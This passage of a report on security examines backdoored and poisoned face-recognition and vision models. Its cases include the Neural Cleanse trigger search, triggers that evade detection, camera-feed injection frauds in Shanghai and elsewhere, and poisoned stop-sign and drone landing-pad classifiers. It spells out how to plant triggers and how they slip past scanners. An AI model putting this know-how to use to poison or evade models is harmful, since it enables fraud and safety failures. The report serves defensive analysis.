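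In systems that compare embeddings, escaping recognition should be easier than impersonation. With the extractors that Le Roux and colleagues poisoned, an intruder needed an accomplice's record in the small region where the extractor places triggered faces. A wanted man needs no such record, because the trigger should move his face's embedding away from his own record. Le Roux and colleagues did not measure this directly. They counted matches between pairs of triggered faces, but it is hard to see how most people's triggered faces could match each other and still match their own ordinary records. He would still need somebody to poison the extractor's training data, perhaps at a supplier and long before the cameras were installed.

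### The contest behind the announcement

The Duke announcement followed a prize at HackML, a student contest that New York University ran in November 2019 as part of its annual CSAW security games. The Army Research Office funded the winning software with a nine-month grant of up to $60,000. The office was also one of four top-level sponsors of the games, according to NYU Tandon's *World’s most comprehensive student cybersecurity games announce winners of CSAW 2019* (2019), so Biometric Update's statement that the Army funded the competition is roughly right.

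The Army and Duke write that teams received ten images of each of 1,284 people and had to find the trigger hidden in the pictures of a few of them. But according to the organisers at NYU Tandon, teams from around the world first submitted compromised models, which the organisers anonymised and gave to other teams to reverse-engineer and "heal". The difference matters because a defender who has only the finished model can't look through the poisoned photographs for a suspicious cap and must infer the trigger from the model's behaviour.

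The contest's starter kit, *CSAW-HackML-2019*, fits the organisers' version. It contains a backdoored model, clean images for training and testing, a picture of sunglasses to use as a trigger, and a script that prints clean accuracy and attack success rate. Helen Li, who led the Duke group with Yiran Chen, also seems to have been describing the search of a model. She told Duke's press office that the software scans all the classes, flags those that show "strong responses", and then finds the region where the trigger sits. The last step is to recover the trigger's shape and colour, which might show, for example, that two connected ovals in front of the eyes are sunglasses.

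The prize is weak evidence that the software works. The programme by NYU Center for Cybersecurity (2019) lists five finalist teams, three of which had entered only attacks, so Duke's only rival for the defence prize in the final was a team from NYU Abu Dhabi that had entered both an attack and a defence. Neither Duke nor the Army gives a detection rate or the number of false alarms. The attacks were fairly realistic, though, because in one part of the contest the backdoor had to respond to a physical prop held near a person's face during a photo shoot. NYU Tandon's *At CSAW 2019, virtuous hackers take on AI, 3D printing, deepfakes* (2019) had also suggested a trigger that makes the network identify a face as a hat. That would suit a fugitive better than the Frank Smith trick, because the system would record no person.

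MaryAnne Fields, who managed the Army programme, called the Duke solution "very scalable". FedScoop pointed out that the test set held about 12,000 images, while some face databases hold more than half a billion. Li herself warned that the search becomes "exponentially" harder as image resolution rises.

### How a program searches for a trigger

Duke and the Army explain the search only in outline. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, had already presented a method that many later researchers used as a baseline. In its threat model, the defender has downloaded a finished model or paid a contractor to train one. The defender has the model and some clean, correctly labelled pictures, but has never seen the poisoned ones and does not know what the trigger looks like.

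Someone would normally have to paint over a large part of each picture to make a clean model identify many different people as Anna. If the model has a backdoor that leads to Frank Smith, a small patch in the right place is enough to make it identify everyone as Frank Smith. The program therefore looks for a backdoor by working out, for each name in turn, how little of the picture it has to change to make the model give that name.

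It stamps a candidate trigger onto each clean picture just as an attacker would, with a mask and a pattern, to get a stamped picture x′. The mask m can take any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, so it also sets the opacity and the program can adjust it gradually. For a chosen name y, the program then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean pictures. The first term measures how far the model's answer f(x′) is from the chosen name. It is small when the stamped faces all come out as y. The second term adds up the values in the mask and so penalises a large trigger. The number λ balances the two, and the program keeps adjusting it so that more than 99% of the pictures still receive the chosen name. At the end, the program has the smallest trigger it could find for that name, and it starts again with the next one.

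After it has tried every name, the program checks whether one trigger is suspiciously small. Suppose a model recognises seven people and the masks add up to 20, 70, 80, 90, 100, 105 and 120. The median is 90. The distances from it are 70, 20, 10, 0, 10, 15 and 30, and their median is 15. Wang and colleagues multiply this by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, which gives about 22.2. The smallest mask lies 70 below the median, so its anomaly index is 70 / 22.2, or about 3.15. The program counts any mask below the median with an index above 2 as a backdoor, so it flags the person with the mask of 20 and passes the person with the mask of 70, whose index is 0.9.

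Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models, four of which recognised faces. All six scored above 3, while clean versions of the same models scored below 2. The largest test they built themselves used 1,283 people from the YouTube collection that Chen and colleagues had also used, and its trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the picture. The program flagged the targeted person and 23 others. At 14.6 seconds per name, the scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. A faster version, which dropped unpromising names early, took 1.3 hours and wrongly flagged nine people.

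The recovered trigger may look nothing like the real one. An earlier team had planted backdoors in two face models by targeting particular neurons. For these models, the program found patterns that were less than a sixth of the size of the originals and in a different part of the picture, but set off the backdoor just as well. A scan could therefore correctly identify Frank Smith as the target but lead the guards to look for the wrong object.

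### Removing what the search finds

Duke and the Army both said that removing the backdoor was outside the scope of the challenge, although the organisers had asked for healing. Ximing Qiao, one of the two students on the winning team, expected that a defender who knows the trigger could easily remove the backdoor by retraining the model to ignore it.

Wang and colleagues had some success with that approach. They stamped the recovered trigger onto a fifth of a small set of clean pictures, kept the correct names, and trained the model on the set for one more pass. The original triggers' success rate fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. Training on clean pictures alone left the rate above 93% in the four models with ordinary poisoning, so the recovered trigger clearly caused the drop in those models.

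In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a three-by-three-pixel trigger in a model that sorts small pictures into ten categories. They searched for the trigger repeatedly from different random starting points and found a different one each time. Many were more effective than the planted trigger. The model had evidently learned to respond to a family of patterns. When they retrained it on a single recovered trigger, the original still worked between 2.4% and 51.4% of the time, depending on the pattern.

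They therefore trained a second network to produce many triggers from random noise, penalising it when a trigger was too weak and rewarding it when its triggers differed from one another. Retraining on these varied triggers cut the original trigger's success rate to between 1.2% and 5.9% for all 51 black-and-white patterns they tested. But the defender had to know roughly how large the trigger was, and the experiments used no faces. It is not known whether the method would work when the trigger is a ball cap, whose shape in the image changes as the head turns.

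### Triggers that escape the search

The search compares sizes, so an attacker can defeat it with a large trigger. On a traffic-sign model, Wang and colleagues could no longer detect the backdoor when the square trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or about 19% of the picture. On the YouTube faces, they could still detect squares covering 39%, because turning one face into another normally takes a much larger change. The attacker can also plant backdoors for so many names that a small mask is no longer unusual. On the traffic signs, this defeated the search once more than eight of the 43 signs had a backdoor.

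Neural Cleanse was also among the four defences that failed against real objects when Wenger and colleagues photographed people wearing sunglasses and bandanas. A cap is the same kind of object. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes attacks with triggers designed to evade Neural Cleanse. On a set of small images, the attacks produced anomaly indices of 1.65 and 0.81, so it classified both models as clean. On a second set, it detected a backdoor but recovered the wrong triggers.

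The most relevant gap for a wanted man is the backdoor that works only on certain people. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that makes the model identify everybody as Frank Smith. The fugitive only needs the cap to work for him, and would prefer that it had no effect on anyone else. Whoever poisons the data can add pictures of him in the cap under the name Frank Smith, together with pictures of other people in the same cap under their own names. The model should then learn to respond to the cap only when he wears it, which would also stop it from misidentifying other people in the cap as Frank Smith. The poisoner would need pictures of the fugitive, and the model would have to include a category for him.

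*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) tested a backdoor that turns one category into one other. Neural Cleanse flagged categories 0, 1 and 2 as targets, but the real target was category 7. Wang and colleagues had foreseen this problem and proposed searching every pair of categories separately, which worked on a model that reads handwritten digits. With 1,283 people, the search would take 1,283 times the original 5.2 hours, or about nine months on the same processor. They suggested a shortcut that would cut this time sharply but left its evaluation to later work.

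Newer detectors have improved on part of this. The 2025 method of Raj and colleagues looks for wearable objects, so it suits the ball cap much better than a search for small patches does. But it also flags half of all clean models, so if one model in a hundred were poisoned, only about one alarm in fifty would be genuine. An army that scans every model it buys would need another way to tell the genuine alarms from the false ones.

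### Triggers that nobody planted

Some of these false alarms may not be errors, because a model can have what Fields, speaking to FedScoop, called natural triggers. If a man labelled "Frank" wears a hat in all his training pictures, the model may identify every man in a hat as Frank, or miss Frank when he isn't wearing one. This is almost exactly what happens in the Frank Smith story, except that no hacker is involved. The HackML set has only ten pictures of each person, so it is quite conceivable that someone would wear a hat in all of them.

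Fields saw a trade-off in which a larger database gives an enemy more opportunities to insert manipulated pictures, while a smaller one makes accidental regularities more likely. This is true, but the number of pictures is only a rough guide to either problem, because a small collection from a trusted photographer who asks everybody to take off their hats would avoid both.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 of these accidental, or "natural", backdoors in 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet. Existing scanners, built to find planted triggers, found at most 65. Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit either.

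A fugitive with access to a copy of the surveillance model, or perhaps a similar one, would therefore not need anyone to poison it. His friends could run the same search program as the defender, pick a pattern that the model already confuses with another person, and try to turn it into something he can wear. That is an input attack in this report's terms, and guarding the training data would not prevent it. Many patterns that work in a computed image will fail on a real hat, so the danger is smaller than the figure of 315 suggests.

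Accidental regularities can also help someone poison a model deliberately. According to *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), objects that happen to appear alongside the main subject in public collections such as ImageNet can serve as triggers if an attacker changes the labels. The attacker then doesn't need to stage or edit any photographs.

A defender who only wants a sound model can repair both kinds of trigger in the same way. Wang and colleagues also retrained their model on the falsely flagged names, and it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The cause matters when the defender wants to know whether anyone attacked the model. A small trigger for Frank Smith is a reason to check his photographs, but by itself it proves very little about who put them there.

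### When the fugitive is an ordinary citizen

The Military.com article includes a US Army photographer's picture of a conference attendee trying on glasses designed to thwart facial recognition. Soldiers on a secret assignment and many civilians have good reasons to avoid foreign cameras.

Several research groups have built tools for people who want to avoid facial recognition. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) released *Fawkes*, a program that slightly alters a user's photographs before they are posted online. It is meant to thwart companies that collect pictures from the web without permission and train face-recognition models on them. For each photograph, Fawkes picks a different person and searches for a small, inconspicuous change that moves the photograph's embedding towards that person's. A model trained on the altered pictures associates the user's name with the wrong region of the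 embedding space, so it should fail to identify the user when a street camera later films their unaltered face.

By the definitions used in this field, Fawkes is data poisoning. It leaves the labels correct and uses no trigger, so it is not a backdoor, but its user, like the man in the ball cap, wants to avoid being recognised. Shan, Wenger and colleagues reported that it protected users more than 95% of the time, and more than 80% when the company also had some unaltered pictures. Four of the six people who wrote the Fawkes paper had also worked on Neural Cleanse, a well-known defence against poisoned models.

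Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) designed *LowKey* for systems that compare a new face with a gallery of stored ones. The altered photograph corrupts the person's reference record, so the method works even if the company never trains a model on it. The researchers reported that, with *LowKey*, Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial services correctly identified fewer than 1% of people.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) replied in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. Their main point was that a user cannot improve the alteration after posting a photograph, while a company can store the picture and wait for a better model. They found that newer extractors undid some of the protection even though nobody had built them with Fawkes or LowKey in mind. A company that does not want to wait can download the tool, run it on pictures of many people, and train a model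 to ignore the alterations by giving it both altered and unaltered pictures under the correct names. They also showed that a company can detect altered pictures.

This argument is persuasive against tools that shift a face a little within an existing embedding space, but it does not apply to the ball cap. The poisoned pictures in that story link a visible object to a false name, and a new model trained on them would learn the same link. Retraining would help the Army only if the Army also found the pictures or corrected their labels.

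The temporary protection Fawkes offers still has some value. A person hiding from a stalker this year may not mind if a model recognises him in five years. The protection is worth much less to a demonstrator in a police state, because the police can keep footage of the demonstration and run facial recognition on it again. People whose unaltered photographs are already online also gain less.

The technical literature would call the Fawkes user an attacker and the company a defender, because the company owns the model and the user makes it fail. Many readers would reverse these roles, since the company took the photographs without asking and the user changed only his own pictures. On this view, a method for training models to ignore the alterations is an attack on the user's privacy.

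One serious objection to Fawkes is that it cannot check who is using it. The cartel boss in the Biometric Update article could run it on his holiday photographs, and police who are looking for him, or for a missing child, may have a court order and a legitimate need for a working system. Fawkes may also harm people who don't use it. If a user's record has moved to the region where another person's face belongs, a system that films that person might identify them as the user. Similarly, when the man in the ball cap is misidentified as Frank Smith, Smith may have to explain a sighting at a border crossing he has never visited.

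The wording of the ball-cap story leads readers to assume, without thinking about it, that the wearer should be stopped. Duke's term "bad actors" implies guilt, the Army's "targeted person" could be anyone the Army is looking for, and a drug lord gets little sympathy. A dissident escaping the cameras of the government he opposes would use the same trigger and the same poisoned photographs, and Neural Cleanse would help that government catch him. A threat model can specify what each wearer wants and can change, but someone still has to decide whether stopping him is good.

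Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues advise people who object to facial recognition to seek legal protection instead. That is sound advice when a private company collects the pictures and a court can stop it, but it offers little to dissidents, because the government they oppose writes the law.

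## The Shanghai tax-invoice fraud and attacks on the camera feed

The Shanghai case is real, unlike the examples of the office intruder and the man in the ball cap. Criminals got past a government face check, and prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou. Organisations that promote AI security now cite the case as a reason to protect AI systems, but the original reporting does not support the figure they give for losses.

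### How the fraud worked

The fullest account in English is the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, which draws on a 2021 report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph. Starting in 2018, Wu and Zhou used a shell company to supply clients with false tax invoices. Chinese companies issue invoices through a government platform, and the tax authorities use them to track payments and catch tax evasion. The platform checked users' identities by filming their faces with a phone.

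The pair bought other people's personal data and high-definition photographs on an online black market. They then used an app to turn the photographs into videos of the people nodding, shaking their heads, blinking and opening their mouths. Many liveness checks require these movements because a printed photograph cannot make them.

The fraudsters used a special phone to replace the camera's picture with prepared videos. An unnamed suspect explained that the camera never started and that the platform received the video instead. "The system accepted that I was in front of the camera," the suspect said. They could also have played the videos on a screen in front of the phone, but a liveness check may notice reflections or the edge of the screen.

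MITRE's *added camera hijack case study*, an early write-up contributed by an employee of the Chinese technology group Ant/Alibaba, explains how the phones replaced the camera feed. The attackers bought cheap handsets with a customised version of Android and a virtual camera app, and loaded the video into the app. Face-recognition software normally receives the camera's picture through the operating system, but the altered system on these phones passed on the app's video instead.

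None of this cost much. *Fraudsters Use Deepfake Biometrics to Hack China's Taxation System* (Weiss, 2021) puts the phone's price at 1,650 yuan (about US$250). *谁在出卖我们的人脸信息？* (颜, 闫 and 陈, 2020), a Xinhua report from July 2020, described a seller who offered 20,000 sets of face photographs for half a yuan each. Other traders sold tools for animating photographs, with tutorials. The weakness was also publicly known. XinhuaNet's *Beware! Waving your hands in pictures may result in fingerprint theft* (2019) quoted Deng Huijie, a professor at Singapore Management University, warning that software could imitate the nods and blinks required in face checks.

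The people who made the videos may have been suppliers to the fraud rather than its organisers. 袁 (2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, reported a press conference by the same district's prosecutors about what appears to be the same case. The video makers had helped the invoice sellers get past the government platform, and had used the same method to get other customers into government, security, payment and shopping apps. On this account, they wanted to sell a service, and the tax platform was one of several targets. They were eventually held liable for infringing citizens' personal information, a different crime from that of the invoice sellers.

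### How 500 million yuan became a loss

The prosecutors valued the false invoices at 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million), the total of the amounts written on them. In this trade, a client pays the seller a fee for a false invoice, rather than the amount written on it. He then enters the invoice in his accounts as an expense he never had, which lowers his taxable profit.

The English-language accounts give neither the sellers' real fee nor the real tax loss. If the fee was 2%, a figure invented for illustration, the sellers would make 2,000 yuan on an invoice for 100,000 yuan, and 10 million yuan (about US$1.5 million) on invoices for 500 million. The South China Morning Post reports that the group made "millions of yuan", which fits a fee much better than the full 500 million. A client who pays China's standard 25% tax on company profits would save up to 25,000 yuan with an invoice for 100,000.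 At that rate, the treasury would have lost at most 125 million yuan (about US$19 million), and less if some clients paid a lower rate or made no profit. The prosecutors described the invoices as ordinary VAT invoices, which generally do not let a client reclaim VAT as well.

Weiss gave the sum as the value of the invoices, which were "worth as much as 500 million yuan". Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* gave it as the pair's proceeds, reporting that they had allegedly "netted" the whole amount. In March 2023, AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, recorded that two individuals sent invoices to "supposed clients" and were able to "fraudulently collect $77 million". That November, a fact sheet from MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, listed "losses of over $77 million".

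The increase from US$76.2 million to US$77 million probably reflects only a different exchange rate, since 500 million yuan converts to the first figure at 6.56 yuan to the dollar and to the second at 6.49. The mistake is calling the value of the invoices a loss, because that value is about four times the most that the treasury could have lost in the example above.

### What the case is evidence for

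MITRE's fact sheet advertises ATLAS, a public collection of methods for attacking AI systems, illustrated with case studies. Under the heading "Why AI Security?", the Shanghai fraud is the only attack listed with a monetary figure. ATLAS includes both crimes and tests. PromptRiskDB's *Consumer Hardware*, which copies ATLAS data, labels the Shanghai fraud an "incident". PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* labels its case an "exercise" because MITRE's own staff carried out the attack on a commercial service. Estimates of how common attacks are that rely on counting ATLAS cases should separate the two.

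PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* breaks the Shanghai fraud into eight steps. The attackers collect identities and photographs, register accounts with the tax system, and buy phones. They obtain the altered Android software with the virtual camera, and a program for animating photographs. Then they present the video, pass the check and send out the invoices. They never add, alter or relabel a training image, and the method doesn't require them to know how the model was trained.

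AVID files the case under "adversarial example", a term that normally refers to an input computed to make a model give a wrong answer. The Shanghai videos were simpler. The model matched each face to the right citizen, but the system wrongly accepted that the citizen was in front of the phone. MITRE's phrase "adversarial attack" is defensible as a broad description, but readers could easily take it to mean something closer to the printed spectacle frames described earlier.

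The case shows that criminals will attack a face check for money, that the check can be the weakest part of an official process, and that an attacker with a modest budget can exploit it for a long time. It is poor evidence for the danger of data poisoning. Researchers who poisoned liveness checks had to alter at least half of the live photographs to make a check accept one chosen fake every time, while this gang needed a phone and a video. MITRE does not claim that anybody poisoned the tax platform's model. However, confirmed poisoning incidents are rare, and a reader who sees the US$77 million cited in a general appeal for AI security may well take it as evidence for unrelated defences.

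### A test by a company that sells the defence

In December 2025, MITRE published another camera-feed attack in ATLAS, this one on the "know your customer" (KYC) identity checks that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges run when a customer opens an account on a phone. In-house testers at iProov (2025), a company that sells face verification, carried out the attack.

The testers collected personal details and face photographs online and registered an account with a financial services app. On a desktop computer, a program called Faceswap replaced the tester's face with the victim's in live video. Open Broadcaster Software, a common streaming program, sent the video to an Android phone, where an app called Virtual Camera: Live Assist replaced the camera feed with this video. The liveness check accepted the video, and the financial app verified the tester.

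This attack is more flexible than the one in Shanghai. Wu and Zhou had to prepare their videos in advance, so they could have failed an unexpected instruction. A live face swap copies the tester's movements, so he can follow an instruction to turn his head. The virtual camera also worked on a phone that had not been "rooted", or modified to give its owner full control of the operating system. An app that checks only for rooted phones would not have detected the attack.

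Nobody lost any money in the attack, which Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, places in a test environment. The copy of the ATLAS record in PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification* ends by describing harm that the researchers "could then have caused". iProov's announcement names no financial app and gives no number of attempts. One success shows that the attack can work, but not how often or against how many apps.

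iProov also described the publication as "independent, third-party validation", although its own employees ran the test and the announcement does not mention that MITRE repeated it. The announcement urges customers to choose vendors tested against a European standard for injection attacks. A month earlier, iProov (2025) had announced that its own product had passed that test. None of this makes the result false, and the tools are easy to obtain. It is a reason to look for evidence from somebody with less to sell.

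The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed eight camera-injection tools that researchers had found on darknet forums, Telegram and other social media. Three were free, and the others cost between about US$10 and US$3,000. Only three of the eight could stream live video. Most went out of sync when an app asked for a random movement, and they generally failed against verification software with built-in checks on the phone and the app. The review also covered 17 face-swapping programs, of which five could work in real time and three could also feed a virtual camera. These findings are less alarming than iProov's but also less certain, because the researchers judged the face-swapping programs from their published descriptions, did not test the injection tools against every commercial product, and stopped collecting tools in April 2025.

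### Frauds that police have reported since

A recent case comes from Thai Binh, a province in northern Vietnam. *Vietnam police crack down on first-ever money laundering case involving AI* (Dinh, 2025) reported in early June that police had started criminal proceedings. According to VietnamPlus' *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering*, 21 people face charges of gambling and money laundering. They hired people to open bank accounts and moved the takings of an online betting site through those accounts. Vietnamese banks require a face check for any transfer of 10 million dong (US$392) or more, so the gang generated videos of the account holders with AI and used them to approve the transfers.

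The police estimate that the gang laundered more than 1 trillion dong, or US$39.2 million, between September 2024 and April 2025. Like the Shanghai invoice figure, this one needs care, because the money came from gamblers who had chosen to bet. It measures how much passed through the accounts, not how much was stolen from a bank. The videos still saved the gang a lot of work. The gang moved about 200 billion dong a month, which would have required 2,000 face checks a month even in transfers of 100 million dong each. Bringing in the hired account holders for all of them would hardly have been practical.

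The police account does not specify whether the gang replaced the camera feed or held a screen up to a phone. Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof to launder $39M* describes a very similar case in Ninh Binh, also in northern Vietnam, with 14 arrests and again 1 trillion dong. The hired account holders in that case had each supplied a 30-second video of their face. Both reports describe their case as the first of its kind in Vietnam, and the sums are so similar that adding them could count the same money twice.

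A case from the Chinese city of Jiaozhou is closer to the Shanghai method. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026), police there broke up a group in June 2026 that had bought names, identity numbers and photographs for less than two dollars a person. The group animated the photographs and fed the videos through a virtual camera into the identity checks of social media and short-video apps. It allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts, which suggests that a method from 2018 still worked on large platforms eight years later.

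Spanish police arrested a man in Murcia for allegedly trying to fool identity checks conducted by video call. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster's cover* (2026) describes 38 attempts to obtain digital signatures in the names of more than 30 people. The man held a forged identity card up to the webcam and lit it with coloured bulbs to imitate holograms, while software changed his face to match the photograph on the card. During one call, the software failed briefly and his real face appeared. The police have not said how many attempts succeeded.

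Some deepfake frauds involve larger sums but no face check. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* covers a US indictment of three men accused of imitating company bosses in phone and video calls and persuading employees to transfer money. Unlike the figures from Shanghai and Thai Binh, the US$129 million is the amount allegedly stolen. Even a perfect face-recognition system would not have prevented the theft, because the employees made the transfers themselves.

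### Checks on the phone and the camera path

An app that verifies a user's face usually runs on the user's own phone, so an attacker can alter the operating system, the camera software and sometimes the app itself. The defences therefore try to determine whether the phone has been modified, whether the picture comes from a real camera, and whether the video behaves like a live recording.

The app can check the phone for signs of rooting and for programs that intercept its requests to the camera. Half of the injection tools in the World Economic Forum's review needed such control over the phone. These checks would have had a good chance of catching the customised phones in Shanghai, but iProov's testers did not need a rooted phone.

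An app can check where its video comes from by listing the cameras that the device reports, accepting only the built-in ones, and rejecting any session in which the camera changes partway through. This is harder when the virtual camera is installed as a driver, the software an operating system uses to communicate with hardware, because every app then sees what looks like an ordinary camera. *Virtual camera detection* proposes training a model to tell real cameras from virtual ones, and notes that earlier publications give little insight into how well such detection works in practice.

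The app can also test for responses that are difficult to prepare in advance. It can ask for movements in a random order and measure how quickly the face responds, or flash colours on the screen and look for the changing light on the skin. A fixed video of a nod and a blink fails if the app asks for a turn to the left. A live face swap can follow the instruction, but it often responds late, flickers, or gets the light wrong. A glitch of this sort exposed the man in Murcia, although a more powerful computer might have prevented it. *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (Biometric Update, 2026) argued that injection detection could have protected the Spanish certificate provider, because checks on the camera path do not depend on the quality of the fake.

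Buyers need to know which attacks a product's certificate covers. The older international standard, ISO/IEC 30107, covers presentation attacks, such as masks and photographs. Slides by iProov (2023) still listed no recognised standard for injection attacks. The CEN specification described earlier, TS 18099, has since filled that gap in Europe, and the US government's digital identity guidelines now include controls against injection. Vietnamese rules require banks' online service providers to meet the ISO standard, according to the Biometric Update report on Ninh Binh, but a system can meet it and still accept a video that never went through the camera. Vietnam also requires checks on the phone itself, as the title of Lao Dong's *Banking applications must automatically stop if signs of fraud or illegal intervention* indicates.

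Better detection would have solved only part of these frauds. The account holders in Thai Binh were working for the gang, so they could have shown their real faces whenever the gang paid them to. Injection detection would have made the laundering slower and more expensive, but the bank would still have had to notice that hundreds of accounts were moving money for somebody else. In Shanghai, the tax office could have limited how much a new company may invoice before an official looks at its business, since a shell company that suddenly issues large invoices is suspicious regardless of whose face is on the account.

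Cleaning the training data would not have stopped any of these frauds, and nobody has reported poisoned training images in any of them. If the Shanghai tax platform had retrained its face-matching model on flawless data, the model would have recognised citizens slightly better, including those in the stolen photographs, and so would have been slightly more likely to accept the videos.

Training the liveness check on animated photographs labelled as fakes might have helped it detect the distortions that cheap animation software leaves around the eyes and mouth. This would have been a defence against an attack on the model's input rather than a repair of damage to its training. The fraudsters could also have responded by buying better software. A check that rejects any video from a virtual camera does not need retraining each time the fakes improve.

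## A poisoned landing-pad detector and the drone crash

Cleaning the training data could protect a drone that finds its landing pad with a camera, though it would not have stopped the fraudsters in Shanghai. In this scenario, an attacker poisons the pictures used to train a model to recognise landing pads. He later puts a small pattern on a real pad, which makes the model misread the pad, and the drone crashes. Researchers have tested the misreading on stored pictures, but the idea that it causes an accident comes from an older example about cars.

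### A yellow note on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who lacks the computing power to train a model and pays someone else to do it. The customer tests the finished model on pictures the trainer has never seen, and accepts it if it gets enough of them right. The trainer is the attacker and can add false examples, change the training settings or even write the weights by hand, as long as the model passes the test.

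The researchers used 8,612 US pictures from a car's camera. Their model found road signs in the pictures and sorted them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They pasted an image of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a sticky note, onto copies of the stop signs and labelled the copies as speed limits. The models backdoored with the square, bomb and flower then misread 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of marked stop signs as speed limits. On unmarked signs their average accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a clean model, so a customer who looked only at the average would probably have accepted them. A customer who checked each type of sign might have rejected the bomb model, whose accuracy on speed limits was 76.3%, against 88.3% for the clean model.

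Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. They made sure no cars were nearby and took the note down afterwards. They tested only one photograph and did not connect the model to a car.

In another version, the attacker wanted any wrong answer. The backdoored model correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the yellow square. A clean model correctly classified 82.0% of signs with the square and 90.0% without it. The square itself therefore lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points, and the backdoor caused the rest of the drop.

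Later papers gave the accident more emphasis. A caption in *Februus* (2019), which presents a defence against backdoors, describes the example as a self-driving car running a stop sign and possibly causing a "catastrophic accident". The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) cites a physical test in which a model mistook a stop sign with a sticker for a 100 km/h speed limit sign, and warns of a serious traffic accident. *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) prints a picture of a marked stop sign directly above one of a marked landing pad.

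The stop-sign and landing-pad attacks affect the model in similar ways, because both tie a small pattern to a wrong label. The consequences differ because a car that misses a stop sign keeps driving into the junction, while an aircraft that fails to recognise a landing pad has no cue to descend.

### Five thousand pictures of landing pads

Ahmari and colleagues, most of them at North Carolina A&T State University, set their study in urban air mobility, which covers air taxis, cargo drones and medical flights over cities. They flew a custom-built drone over several landing pads and extracted more than 5,000 pictures from its videos. They used 60% for training, 20% for checks during training and 20% for the final test.

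The trigger was a small chessboard pattern. The researchers tested 5x5, 10x10 and 15x15 versions and chose the smallest, which they considered effective and hard to notice, but they gave no figures for the other two. They added the pattern to 30% of the training pictures (about 900 of 3,000) and gave those pictures wrong labels. The model was VGG16, an older image network already trained on everyday photographs, with new final layers for landing zones and obstacles. After 240 passes through the data, it correctly labelled 96.4% of clean pictures but only 73.3% of pictures with the chessboard.

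That is a substantial drop, but far smaller than in the stop-sign experiment. The model still gave the right answer for nearly three in four marked pictures, although the attacker had altered almost a third of the training data. Ahmari and colleagues give no separate attack success rate, so readers have to infer the backdoor's strength from the accuracy. The model misread at most 26.7% of the marked pictures, and some of those errors may have nothing to do with the backdoor, since the model also misread 3.6% of clean pictures. The chessboard might also confuse a clean model a little, as the yellow square did, but they do not report that comparison.

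The average may also make the attack look weaker than it was. The model has 15,241,025 parameters, exactly as many as VGG16 would have with one extra layer of 1,024 units and a single output, so it probably makes a yes-or-no classification, such as whether a landing zone is safe. If the backdoor pushes the output towards "no" for every marked picture, pictures for which "no" is correct cannot count as errors. If half of the marked pictures were in that group, a perfect attack would reduce accuracy only to 50%, and an accuracy of 73.3% could mean that up to 53.4% of the other half were misclassified.

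The clean accuracy figure also needs caution. Neighbouring video frames look almost the same, so if the researchers split the dataset frame by frame, the training set may have contained near-copies of the test images, and the model would be less accurate at an unfamiliar pad.

The team used the drone only to collect the pictures, and never flew the poisoned model or connected it to landing software. The abstract describes the study as a test of DroNet, a 2018 network that produces a steering angle and a probability of collision, but the model in the experiment was a picture classifier whose output controlled nothing. A symposium abstract from the same group, *Evaluating Trojan Attack Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Landing Systems for Urban Air Mobility*, reports the same two accuracies, again names DroNet, and concludes that defences are urgently needed.

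Neither experiment tested a defence. Ahmari and colleagues mention an evaluation framework for identifying infected models, but it compares accuracy on clean pictures and pictures marked with the trigger, so a buyer could use it only if they already knew the trigger.

They do not identify the attacker either. In *BadNets* the attacker was the contractor who trained the model. Here the attacker would have to alter and relabel hundreds of pictures that the research team had filmed itself, and later get the pattern onto a landing pad. An employee or a labelling contractor might manage to change the pictures and labels, but an outsider would find it hard. Anyone who can reach the pad could also leave a crate on it, but a small pattern is less conspicuous and would work at any pad used by aircraft with the same model.

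### From a wrong label to a crash

An aircraft approaching a pad takes many pictures of it. Suppose that the landing software looks at five frames and goes with the majority, and that each frame is wrong with probability p = 0.267, independently of the others. The vote fails if three, four or all five frames are wrong:

P(wrong vote) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms come to 10.2%, 1.9% and 0.1%, so the vote would be wrong in about 12% of approaches. If the frames always succeeded or failed together, it would be wrong in 26.7%. Both figures are illustrations, because the experiment measured only single pictures. Frames taken moments apart show the same pad in the same light, so their errors would probably occur together, and the higher figure is likely to be closer to the true rate.

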